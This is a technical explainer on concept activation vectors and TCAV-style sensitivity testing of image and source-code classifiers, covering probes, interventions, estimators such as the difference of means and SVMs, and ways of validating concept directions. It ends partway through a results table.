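# Concept-based sensitivity testing of neural network classifiers and its validation

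## What a concept sensitivity test measures

A concept sensitivity test checks whether a trained neural network classifier depends on a property that a person can name, such as stripes in a photograph or a cast to integer in a Java method. A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, an image classifier may sort photographs by animal, and a source-code classifier may sort methods into vulnerable and safe ones. High accuracy does not show which properties the network depends on. A network that recognises melanoma accurately may depend on the lesion or on the surgical ink that often surrounds it. Researchers call a property like the ink a shortcut when the network relies on it to predict the label, as the training data allows, although the task is about something else.

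The best-known concept sensitivity test is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In this line of work, a concept is any property that a person can name and recognise in inputs. In practice, the tester defines a concept by collecting examples that have it.

### A classifier cut in two

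A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The tester picks one layer and splits the classifier there into two functions. The function $f$ maps an input $x$ to the layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces for $x$. The function $h$ maps those activations to the logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. The whole classifier is $h(f(x))$, and $h_k$ is the logit of class $k$.

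A layer's activations for one input form a point in a space with one dimension for each number the layer produces. In *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?* (2022), Ferretti and Saletta adapted TCAV to CuBERT, a network pre-trained on source code. Each layer they examined produces 1,024 numbers for each of 512 positions in the program text, so one Java method becomes a point in a space of 524,288 dimensions.

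To find a concept in such a space, the tester trains a linear classifier on the activations. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "yes" when the total is above zero. The points where the total is zero form a boundary called a hyperplane, which is a straight line with two activations and a flat plane with three. If the hyperplane separates inputs that have the concept from inputs that lack it, the concept direction, or concept activation vector (CAV), is the arrow perpendicular to the hyperplane that points to the side with the concept. We call it $v$ and scale it to length one.

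The other ingredient comes from $h$. The gradient of a logit is a list with one number per activation, each giving the rate at which the logit rises when that activation rises slightly and the rest stay fixed. Seen as an arrow, it points where the logit rises fastest. Concept sensitivity combines the gradient with the concept direction:

$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

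The sensitivity is the rate at which the logit of class $k$ changes when the activations move along the concept direction $v$. As Li explains in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, its sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and $v$, and is positive when that angle is less than 90 degrees. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive.

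### Why a map of pixels or tokens falls short

Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, show the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, overlaid on the picture. A bright patch on a zebra's flank shows where the network is sensitive but not what it responds to, which could be stripes, the contrast of black and white, or the outline of the animal's body. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives this limitation as the reason for moving to concept-based methods. A saliency map also describes only one picture, so anyone who wants to make a claim about zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression.

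Kim and colleagues tested how well people can judge from saliency maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In some training sets the caption always named the right class, and in others it was often random. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two kinds of map and two of the networks, so it is weak evidence against saliency maps in general. However, even a sharper map would still lack a vocabulary for naming concepts.

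The difficulty is greater with source code. A map over a method's tokens (the words and symbols into which the network's preprocessing splits the text) could highlight a cast to integer, which appears in one place. It could hardly show cyclomatic complexity, because that is a property of the whole method. This standard measure starts at one and adds one for every branch, loop, case and Boolean condition. Tokens also enter the network as whole numbers from a vocabulary list. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, but a whole number changed by a tiny amount no longer corresponds to any token.

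A concept defined by examples avoids these problems. The tester gathers pictures of striped things and pictures of other things, and the test measures the network's sensitivity to stripes wherever they occur in the image. The concept need not be one of the network's classes or training labels. In one case, Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept, collected with a search engine, were enough to identify arms as important to the class "dumbbell". However, the test measures sensitivity to whatever the examples have in common, which may differ from what the tester had in mind.

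### Encoded and relied on

A network can encode a concept without relying on it. A concept is encoded at a layer if it can be predicted from the activations there, and the usual evidence is a probe, a classifier trained to make that prediction. A network relies on a concept if its output changes when that concept alone changes. Encoding depends only on $f$, while reliance also depends on $h$. A probe has no access to $h$, so *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) concludes that probing can reveal a correlation between activations and a property without showing whether the property affects the predictions.

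In *ICON decomposition*, for example, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on dermatological photographs after removing every picture that showed the edge of a microscope lens, so it could not learn that a lens predicts melanoma. They then pasted a lens into some of the melanoma pictures in the audit set, the labelled inputs used to test a finished model. The early layers encoded the lens, as they must encode most things visible in a picture, but it had almost disappeared from four layers before the output onwards. In the last two layers, the estimated share of the lens stayed below 1%, even in audit sets where nearly every melanoma picture had one.

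In the code example, Ferretti and Saletta trained a CuBERT model to detect possible divisions by zero. A linear classifier could tell methods with a cyclomatic complexity above ten from simpler ones with about 91% accuracy at all 24 layers, against about 50% for randomly assigned labels. Yet the detector's accuracy seemed unaffected by whether the signal for complexity was strong or weak in new programs they generated. This evidence is weaker than that from the skin images because the generated programs were grammatical but meaningless, and because accuracy only counts right answers, so a logit could shift a good deal without changing any answer.

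Networks probably often encode concepts they do not use, because they can encode a concept without being trained to do so. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew large letters out of small copies of other letters and passed the pictures through an image network with random, untrained weights. A probe on the last convolutional layer identified each letter, large or small, more than 60% of the time, where chance is 4.3%. The untrained network had no task for which it could use either letter. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify by one feature, the irrelevant features became harder to decode, but probes still identified them at above-chance rates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this sort of information as left over from earlier processing. *What do pre-trained code models know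 about code?* (2021) used probes to find syntax, complexity, length and type information in several code models, but these results do not show whether the models use that information.

Even the claim that a concept is encoded holds only for a given probe and dataset. In experiments from *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), a probe for a concept absent from the activations scored about 50%, as it should, but its accuracy rose as the concept became more correlated with a feature that was present. A probe can also miss a concept that is encoded. In the eight code models covered by *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026), a linear probe for vulnerable code scored at most 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a small nonlinear probe did no better. Yet when two versions of the same code were compared, the activations reliably indicated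 which was riskier.

A concept can also affect a network's answer when its probe score is low. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks carry a separate list of activations for each patch of an image. In the middle layers, the activations for patches containing objects affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe read the count well from the activations for those patches, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer.

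### Where to intervene, and how to choose the change

Because reliance concerns what happens under a change, testing for it takes an intervention, a deliberate change to a concept made to observe the effect on the output. Let $x'$ be an input identical to $x$ except for the concept. The reliance of logit $k$ on the concept, for that input, is then

$$h_k(f(x'))-h_k(f(x)),$$

and a tester would normally average it over many inputs. The difficulty is in obtaining $x'$. Erasing a zebra's stripes also alters its brightness and texture, and deleting a cast may change what the program computes. Only in artificial data can the tester usually change one thing at a time. Hermann and Lampinen, for instance, built pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in every combination.

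A tester can make the change in the activations, in the image or in the program text. To make it in the activations, the tester replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x)+\alpha v$ for some step size $\alpha$ and runs only $h$. This is quick and requires no input editing, but the new point may not correspond to any possible input, and $v$ may include other concepts besides the intended one. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, quantifies this concern as the error between the model's behaviour after such a step and its behaviour under the true change. Editing the image or the program runs the whole classifier but has side effects in the input. An edited program must also remain valid code.

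If an intervention on activations has no effect, this may mean only that the tester intervened in the wrong place. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three activations, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the middle activation. A probe can recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first activation, but changing that activation doesn't affect the output. Changing $i$ in the input does affect it, through the middle activation. The network therefore relies on the sum $i+j$, but not on the activation where the probe found it.

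What a test can establish also depends on what the tester records. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys studies that change the input and record a neuron's activation, as well as studies that change the activation and record the output. An experiment that records only the activation tests $f$, so it can establish encoding causally, but the tester must record the output to establish reliance.

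The tester can fix the size and form of the change in advance or find them by search. A fixed step changes every input in the same way, such as by moving it the same distance along $v$ or pasting the same lens into the picture. Concept sensitivity is the limiting case as the step shrinks toward zero. In a search, the tester chooses a quantity to raise or lower, and an algorithm tries many candidates and keeps the best. Ferretti and Saletta used an evolutionary search over programs, with the signed distance from the concept's hyperplane as this quantity, called the fitness function. Search suits program text, which can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and it can find inputs that no dataset contains. But the programs it finds may differ from one another in many ways besides the concept, so the results are less closely tied to the definition of reliance.

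### Stand-ins for reliance

Because researchers can rarely change a concept alone, they measure a related quantity and treat it as the ground truth when judging a test.

One stand-in is accuracy when the concept is withheld. Kim and colleagues tested their caption-trained networks on pictures without captions, reasoning that a network would lose accuracy if it had relied on the caption but not if it had relied on the picture. They called the result an approximate ground truth. Similarly, for networks trained on lens-marked melanoma pictures, Rane and colleagues subtracted accuracy on clean test pictures from accuracy on marked ones.

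The change in output after an edit comes closest to the definition, but its reliability depends on the quality of the edit. It also needs a baseline, because any disturbance flips some outputs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) includes a baseline in its test of a language model with a probe for true and false statements. Removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

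A further stand-in is the share of a layer's variance that an intervention accounts for. Rane and colleagues used it on simulated images whose every attribute they controlled. For a concept $z$ and a layer with standardised activations $H$, the share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H\mid do(z)]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)},$$

where $do(z)$ means setting $z$ by hand while everything else varies as usual. The numerator is how much the average activations move as $z$ runs through its values. Thirteen concepts in the simulation were visible in the images and irrelevant to the label. Together they held 72–84% of the total importance two layers before the logit and 1–2% at the logit itself. At an inner layer, then, this quantity measures encoding, and it approximates reliance only at the output.

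Some studies infer a network's reliance on a concept from whether the concept appeared in its training data. If no training picture contained a lens, they set the reliance on lenses to zero, as Rane and colleagues did for the last two layers of their clean model. This is more a reasonable assumption than a measurement, since an unfamiliar object can still affect a network's output. A network also doesn't necessarily learn a concept that appears in its training data. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pairs of features that predicted the label equally well, the networks consistently favoured colour over shape and shape over texture.

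These measures can disagree about the same model. Rane and colleagues trained one network on data with a lens in 10% of the melanoma pictures, so by the exposure measure it had a shortcut to learn. The lens raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the network whose training data had a lens in 90% of the melanoma pictures. Part of that gap arises because accuracy is averaged over nine diagnostic classes, so a lens in a tenth of one class can raise it by at most about 1.1 points, however strongly the network responds. A gain of 0.2 is consistent with a network that mostly ignores the lens, but also with one that responds strongly to it in pictures it would have classified correctly anyway. To tell these apart, a tester would have to add the lens to individual pictures and compare the melanoma logit before and after.

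## Collecting examples and estimating a concept direction

To estimate a concept direction, a tester chooses inputs with the concept, comparison inputs without it, a layer, and a rule for turning the two groups of activations into one vector. Each choice affects the vector's direction. A poor choice can reverse the sign of the concept sensitivity, so that stripes appear to lower the classifier's score for "zebra".

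### How many examples, and how clean

Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in the dumbbell case, which is near the low end for such studies. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) used 60 pictures with the concept and 60 random ones for each direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) used 200 of each.

In *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (2025), de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite measured how many examples a probe needs. They trained five kinds of probe on eight image classifiers, with half of each training set showing the concept. For concepts relevant to the network's task, accuracy began to level off at about 200 examples in total. With 250, it averaged 97.3% of the highest value they measured. Irrelevant concepts needed more examples, and the probes still predicted them much less accurately.

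Wrong labels do moderate harm if they are random. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels, probe accuracy fell by 9.3% on average, and the loss grew quickly once they flipped more than 30%. Real labelling errors did more harm. In a well-known collection of bird photographs, 18.2% of the labels they checked were wrong, and nearly all of these errors marked an absent attribute as present. Training on those labels lowered accuracy by 13.1%, probably because the errors followed a pattern that the probe could learn. A small set is therefore worth checking by hand. Reusing pictures from the network's training set made no measurable difference in the two datasets where they tried it.

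### What to compare the concept with

The comparison set usually consists of random inputs, so a direction for stripes points from the average picture to the average striped picture. It also includes whatever else distinguishes striped pictures from the rest, such as fur or fabric. A contrasting comparison set can reduce the influence of these other features. If the tester compares striped fabrics with spotted fabrics, the effect of fabric largely cancels, and the direction points from spots to stripes.

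In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) calls this a relative direction from one concept to another. Walker treated each digit as a concept in a small network trained on handwritten digits. The direction from 7 to 0 was similar to the direction from 9 to 0 but quite different from the direction from 6 to 0, so the direction for "zero" depended on the starting digit.

Relative directions need care in interpretation. Suppose the tester estimates each direction as a difference between average activations, written $\mu$. Then for concepts A and B and a random set R,

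$$(\mu_A-\mu_R)-(\mu_B-\mu_R)=\mu_A-\mu_B.$$

The random set cancels, which removes one arbitrary choice. But sensitivity along $\mu_A-\mu_B$ may be positive because A raises the logit or because B lowers it. Telling these apart requires comparing A and B separately with a common set.

In *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues point out that the concept direction can depend strongly on the random comparison inputs, which testers choose rather arbitrarily. As a worst case, they constructed manipulated directions for an image classifier that pushed the sensitivities of chosen classes towards a chosen sign. A comparison set chosen in good faith is unlikely to distort the results as much, but the description "random images" is too vague for anyone to repeat the test.

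### Recording the activations

The tester next picks a layer, runs every example through $f$ and stores that layer's activations. Colours and edges tend to appear in early layers, while more abstract concepts, such as a band-aid, tend to appear closer to the output. For two common image architectures, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used only the last block of layers because the earlier ones did not seem to capture their concepts.

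Many image networks produce a grid of activations. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the grid has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, or 100,352 in total. A direction fitted to all of these numbers has separate weights for each position. If the stripes are always in the middle of the example pictures, the direction represents stripes in the middle. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, 2025) deliberately uses such position-dependent directions to test whether a network responds to a concept in the same way wherever it appears. If position doesn't matter for the test, the tester can average over the 49 positions and keep 2,048 numbers.

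### Rules for fitting the direction

Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the recorded activations, with label $t_i=+1$ for examples with the concept and $t_i=-1$ for the others. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the concept direction is $v=w/\lVert w\rVert$. The most common choice is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max\bigl(0,\;1-t_i(w\cdot a_i+b)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

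The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second term keeps the weights small, with a strength $\lambda$ that the tester sets. Logistic regression replaces the first term with the average of $\log(1+e^{-t_i(w\cdot a_i+b)})$, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the problem round. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label. The least-squares solution is simply the difference between the two average activations, a direction they call PatternCAV:

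$$v\propto\mu_+-\mu_-.$$

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, points from the average of all examples, $\mu$, to the average of those with the concept. With $n_+$ and $n_-$ examples in the two sets,

$$\mu_+-\mu=\frac{n_-}{n_++n_-}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

Schnoor and colleagues note that the PatternCAV and FastCAV vectors therefore differ only in length, so they are identical once scaled to length one. Finding this direction takes little computation because it requires only averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average speedup of 46.4 times over an SVM, which matters when fitting thousands of directions.

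Walker's concept boundary vector uses only examples near the border between two concepts. An algorithm pairs examples from opposite sides, takes the vector from one to the other in each pair, and finds the vector most similar to these on average. On the digit network, this vector nearly always raised the logit of the target digit more than a classifier's weight vector did. This does not show that it represents the concept better, because the logit's gradient would raise the logit fastest of all, and computing the gradient takes no concept examples.

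### More dimensions than examples

Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted directions from 120 images in layers with up to 1,049,600 activations. With so many dimensions, perfect separation of the training examples is almost guaranteed. A direction $w$ and offset $b$ separate the examples perfectly if they solve $w\cdot a_i+b=t_i$ for the activations $a_i$ and label $t_i$ of every example, which at the ResNet50 layer means 120 equations in 100,353 unknowns. Unless some examples are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for any labels, even random ones, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the network encodes the concept. The solutions form a 100,233-dimensional space, and all of them fit the training examples equally well.

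The examples do not determine a unique direction, so the result depends on the fitting procedure. Suppose the two sets are equal in size and a tester fits logistic regression by gradient descent, starting with all weights and $b$ at zero. The first step moves $w$ along $\sum_i t_i a_i$, which is the direction of $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Later steps give more weight to examples near the boundary, and $w$ turns towards the direction with the widest gap between the sets. Stopping early therefore gives a different direction from running to the end. If the weights start at random values instead and there is no weight penalty, training never changes any part of them perpendicular to all the recorded activations, and that part remains in the final direction as noise.

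The penalty has a similar effect to early stopping. Schnoor and colleagues show that the direction found by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to a squared error, approaches the difference of means as the penalty strength $\lambda$ grows. So two testers who both report using "a linear classifier" may have used noticeably different directions.

The difference of means has no such settings, but it does have sampling error. With 60 examples in each set, the error in each coordinate is about $\sqrt{2/60}=0.18$ times that activation's standard deviation. This error is small for one activation but accumulates over many. If a concept shifts only 100 of the 100,352 activations, each by one standard deviation, the true shift has length 10 and the error has length about 58, measured in standard deviations. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions, which is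 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is about 0.17. In a layer with 2,048 activations, the same shift would give about 0.77. Averaging over positions can therefore improve the estimate considerably, provided it does not dilute the concept.

### Why the best separator can miss the concept

A direction for measuring reliance on a concept should follow the change in activations when the concept appears. A classifier's weights are instead trained to separate two sets of examples. Pahde and colleagues argue that the weights also respond to distractors, which are variations in the activations unrelated to the concept.

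Two activations are enough to see this. Suppose stripes raise the first activation by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so the true direction is $(1,0)$. Both activations also rise and fall with the brightness of the picture, which is unrelated to stripes. Let the noise be Gaussian, with this covariance for pictures with and without stripes:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.5\\0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

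With many examples, the difference of means settles on $(1,0)$, because brightness averages out. The best linear separator is instead proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)\propto(1,\,-0.83).$$

The tilted direction points about 40 degrees away from the true direction. The second activation carries no information about stripes on its own, but it indicates brightness, so subtracting most of it from the first cancels much of the noise. The gap between the two averages stays at 1 while the variance falls from 0.6 to 0.18. Accuracy in recognising stripes rises from 74% to 88%, but the tilted direction is a less accurate description of what stripes do to the activations.

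Suppose the logit depends only on the second activation. Stripes then do not affect the logit, and its sensitivity along $(1,0)$ is zero. But its sensitivity along the separator, scaled to length one, is −0.64 for every picture. The TCAV score would therefore be 0, wrongly suggesting that stripes always lower the logit.

Pahde and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they varied the angle of the noise and used a linear model that ignored the concept. The sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero, while the sensitivity along the SVM direction changed with the angle. They also repeated the comparison of directions with 1,024 activations and 100 additional distractors, and again only the SVM direction was inaccurate.

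Scaling causes a related problem. If an activation's values are multiplied by a thousand, the concept's effect on it grows a thousandfold, but its weight in unpenalised logistic regression shrinks a thousandfold. Putting activations on a common scale improved the classifiers' directions in their image experiments, but the difference of means was still closer to the true direction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that an SVM and the difference of means find the same direction in high dimensions. Their proof makes what they call strong assumptions, that the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't change the direction. The two papers agree on the mathematics, and which conclusion applies in practice depends on how correlated the noise in real activations is.

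### The FunnyBirds experiment

To test this on image networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true directions they could compute. They made ten classes of birds with FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from interchangeable parts. Four of the classes each had their own yellow beak, and the other six each had their own coloured wing. All other parts varied at random, so that beak or wing was the only valid clue to the class. Each class had 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures.

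For each picture $x$, they drew a second picture $x'$, replacing the defining part with a random alternative and keeping everything else the same. The true direction for that bird is $f(x)-f(x')$. They compared it with the estimated directions in every convolutional layer of VGG16, an older image classifier. In all 13 layers, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's direction was, although the SVM separated the examples better. The same held for two medical datasets into which they had inserted timestamps or extra brightness.

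This result follows partly from defining the true direction as the average of $f(x)-f(x')$ over many pairs. That average is a difference of means, which gives difference-of-means estimators an advantage. The definition is still the right one for measuring reliance.

The TCAV scores are a more independent check. Pahde and colleagues take a score of 0.5 to mean no influence, so scores should lie far from 0.5 because the networks had to use the defining part. With the difference of means, the average distance from 0.5 over the ten classes reached the maximum of 0.5 for both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, a more compact network. The SVM, logistic, ridge and lasso directions gave smaller distances on both networks, although most of these classifiers recognised their concept in new pictures with over 90% accuracy. For some wings in VGG16, negative noise elsewhere in the picture outweighed the positive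 sensitivity at the wing, so the overall sensitivity had the wrong sign.

On ResNet18, every estimator reached the maximum distance from 0.5, but this may be weak evidence about the quality of the directions. Only an average and a linear layer follow this network's last block, so the gradient at the block's output is the same for every picture, and any direction fitted there would give a score of 0 or 1. The distance from 0.5 also ignores the sign, since it treats 0 and 1 alike. Because every class depended on its concept, the experiment could not show how often a poor direction produces a false alarm, which only the two-dimensional example tested.

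A repair experiment gives more practical evidence. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin dataset, so that networks learned them as a shortcut. They then trained the networks further while penalizing sensitivity along the estimated timestamp direction. On test pictures that all carried a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy rose from 28% to 36% with the SVM direction and to 69% with the difference of means. The choice of direction mattered much less for ResNet50, whose accuracy rose from 51% to 68% with the SVM direction and to 71% with the difference of means.

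A weakness of the difference of means is that it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. As a result, concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties in photographs of celebrities, get similar directions (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025).

### When one direction is not enough

All these estimators assume that adding the concept moves the activations in roughly the same direction for every input. Crabbé and van der Schaar give an example where this fails. A network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras must separate the four animals, but its training doesn't require it to put the two striped ones on the same side of a hyperplane.

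Suppose the layer has two activations, with tigers at $(1,1)$, zebras at $(-1,-1)$, lions at $(1,-1)$ and cows at $(-1,1)$. Four linear logits can tell the animals apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones, and the best line puts one of the four groups on the wrong side. The striped and unstriped animals have the same mean, so the direction of any difference between their means in a finite sample is due to sampling error.

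A test based on that direction can give badly wrong results. Going from lion to tiger is a move up by 2, but going from cow to zebra is a move down by 2. If the fitted direction is $(0,1)$, moving along it raises the tiger logit $a_1+a_2$ and lowers the zebra logit $-a_1-a_2$, so the TCAV score is 1 for tigers and 0 for zebras. The scores are reversed for $(0,-1)$. A tester interested only in zebras can avoid this problem by comparing zebras with cows.

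Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region, the set of points where a classifier detects the concept. The classifier is an SVM with a radial kernel, which gives nearby points more weight than distant ones, so its boundary can curve around several clusters. On networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, it recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than a linear classifier. The advantage was largest in later layers, which have fewer activations, making it harder to separate the examples with a hyperplane.

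Their replacement for the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the fraction of a class's examples that fall inside the region. Across pairs of class and concept, they correlated it with the true share of the class's examples that show the concept:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as a sign that TCAR is more faithful. But TCAR uses only $f$, not the rest of the network, so it measures whether the layer encodes a concept that the class's examples have. If all crows have black wings, TCAR should be near 1 for black wings even if the network recognises crows by their beaks. TCAV is meant to measure the concept's effect on the logit, which need not match how common the concept is in the class.

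Concept gradients keep the link to the logit. The tester trains a nonlinear classifier whose output $g(a)$ rises with the concept, and uses its gradient as a separate direction at each input. The sensitivity becomes

$$\frac{\nabla h_k(a)\cdot\nabla g(a)}{\lVert\nabla g(a)\rVert^2},$$

the change in the logit per unit of change in $g$ when the activations move along $\nabla g$. In the animal example, $g(a)=a_1a_2$ is positive for striped animals and negative for the others. Its gradient is $(1,1)$ at the tigers and $(-1,-1)$ at the zebras, and the sensitivity of each animal's own logit is 1. The price is a more flexible classifier, which can take many shapes between the examples, and its gradient depends on that shape. It also still optimises separation, so correlated noise can tilt its gradients too.

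### Choosing a layer and an estimator

The tester should choose the layer before seeing any TCAV scores, or test several layers and report all the results. The layer with the highest probe accuracy is not necessarily the best, since the network may not use the concept there and the probe can score well by detecting something else. A layer is a poor choice for the TCAV score if only linear steps separate it from the logit, as happens in ResNet18, because every input then has the same sensitivity and the score can only be 0 or 1.

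For measuring sensitivity, the difference of means is the better default because it estimates a change in activations and has no settings to tune. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present. Testers should compute both directions. If the sensitivity changes sign between them, the result depends on how the estimator treats noise, and neither score should be reported alone. If the linear classifier's held-out accuracy is well below a nonlinear classifier's, that suggests a single direction is the wrong model.

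Someone else can repeat the estimate only with a record of each choice:

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Concept examples | The inputs themselves, their source, and who checked the labels |
| Comparison set | The inputs, whether they are random or contrasting, and how many times the tester redrew them |
| Layer | The exact point in the network, and whether the tester averaged over positions |
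| Scaling | Any centring or rescaling of the activations |
| Classifier, if used | The loss, $\lambda$, solver, starting weights, stopping rule and random seed |
| Result | The vector $v$ and the classifier's accuracy on new examples |

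## Checking that the direction stands for the intended concept

A linear classifier trained to recognise horses may separate pictures by whether they show grass, because most photographed horses stand in a pasture. A test along the resulting direction then measures sensitivity to pasture, even though the direction is labelled "horse". Testers usually check a direction by its held-out accuracy, the share of new examples that the linear classifier sorts correctly. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) held out a quarter of the examples for this check. It can detect a direction fitted to noise, but not one fitted to pasture, because the horses in the held-out pictures stand on grass too.

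### Directions trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a classifier can do on such accompanying features alone. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their 148 concepts, all objects such as cars and buildings, came from Broden, a collection in which outlines mark where each object is. For each concept they built what they call a false-positive direction:

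1. Train an ordinary linear classifier on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Run this classifier on more pictures without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 pictures without the concept.
4. Test both classifiers on the same new pictures, 100 with the concept and 100 without, using the correct labels.

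(Their printed pseudocode puts the whole pool of extra pictures into step 3, which seems to be a slip, as the text describes training on the false positives only.)

The second classifier was trained without the concept but still recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. An accuracy of around 80% is therefore weak evidence that a direction stands for its concept.

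The result does not show how much of an ordinary direction is wrong. The false positives for "car" were largely streets and buildings, but those for "dog" seemed to share the features of living animals, such as fur and legs. These features are part of a dog, whereas a street is only part of a car's surroundings, so a direction that includes fur and legs is too broad but still related to the concept.

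The ordinary and false-positive directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Part of the 0.62 follows from the procedure, because both classifiers use the same 50 pictures without the concept and so share their sampling error. Suppose each direction were a difference of means consisting only of sampling error, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ from the two positive sets and $e_0$ from the shared negative set. In a space with many dimensions, these errors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the cosine similarity is

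$$\frac{(e_1-e_0)\cdot(e_2-e_0)}{\lVert e_1-e_0\rVert\,\lVert e_2-e_0\rVert}\approx\frac{\lVert e_0\rVert^2}{2\lVert e_0\rVert^2}=\frac12.$$

So two positive sets with nothing in common could produce a similarity of 0.5. The accuracy of 74% is better evidence, because it comes from pictures that neither classifier was trained on.

False positives can also help repair a direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the ordinary direction's component along the false-positive direction. For "car", an image synthesised from the resulting direction showed less road and vegetation. But this subtraction also removes any real feature of the concept that the false positives share. The alternative is to add the false positives to the negative examples and retrain.

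### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three replacements for plain accuracy.

Hard accuracy is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds have been replaced with random pictures that lack the concept. For example, a horse may appear in a kitchen, where a classifier that depends on grass fails to recognize it. The measure detects reliance on the background but not on other features of the object. Some of the drop in accuracy may also occur because pasting produces pictures that don't look like real photographs.

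The segmentation score uses unedited pictures. At a convolutional layer, the linear classifier's output is a sum of contributions from the positions in the grid. With $P$ positions, constant $b$, and $v_{pc}$ and $a_{pc}$ for weight and activation number $c$ at position $p$, the contribution of a position is

$$\phi_p=\frac{b}{P}+\sum_c v_{pc}\,a_{pc}.$$

The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. A low score can show that a direction relies on the surroundings, but it may also just mean that the object is small. If the contributions were spread evenly over the picture, the score would equal the object's share of the area. The score is therefore more useful for comparing directions on the same pictures than for judging a direction against a fixed threshold.

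Augmentation robustness measures how little the activations move along the direction when an edit leaves the concept in place. The edits are a horizontal flip, conversion to grey, added noise and a new background. If an edit changes the activations by $\Delta a$, the robustness is

$$R=1-\text{average of }\frac{|v\cdot\Delta a|}{\lVert\Delta a\rVert}.$$

The robustness test catches a direction that mixes the concept with colour or scenery. But a meaningless direction passes easily, because a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to any given change in the activations. With 100,352 activations, a random direction would score about 0.997. Robustness is therefore informative only if the direction also detects its concept.

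The comparison covered several estimators. Segmentation directions come from a classifier trained to predict, at each grid position, whether the object is there. Mixed directions average the ordinary and segmentation directions. The pooled versions use the same weights at every position. The table gives averages over five repetitions with 50 training pictures of each kind:

| Estimator | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
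|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
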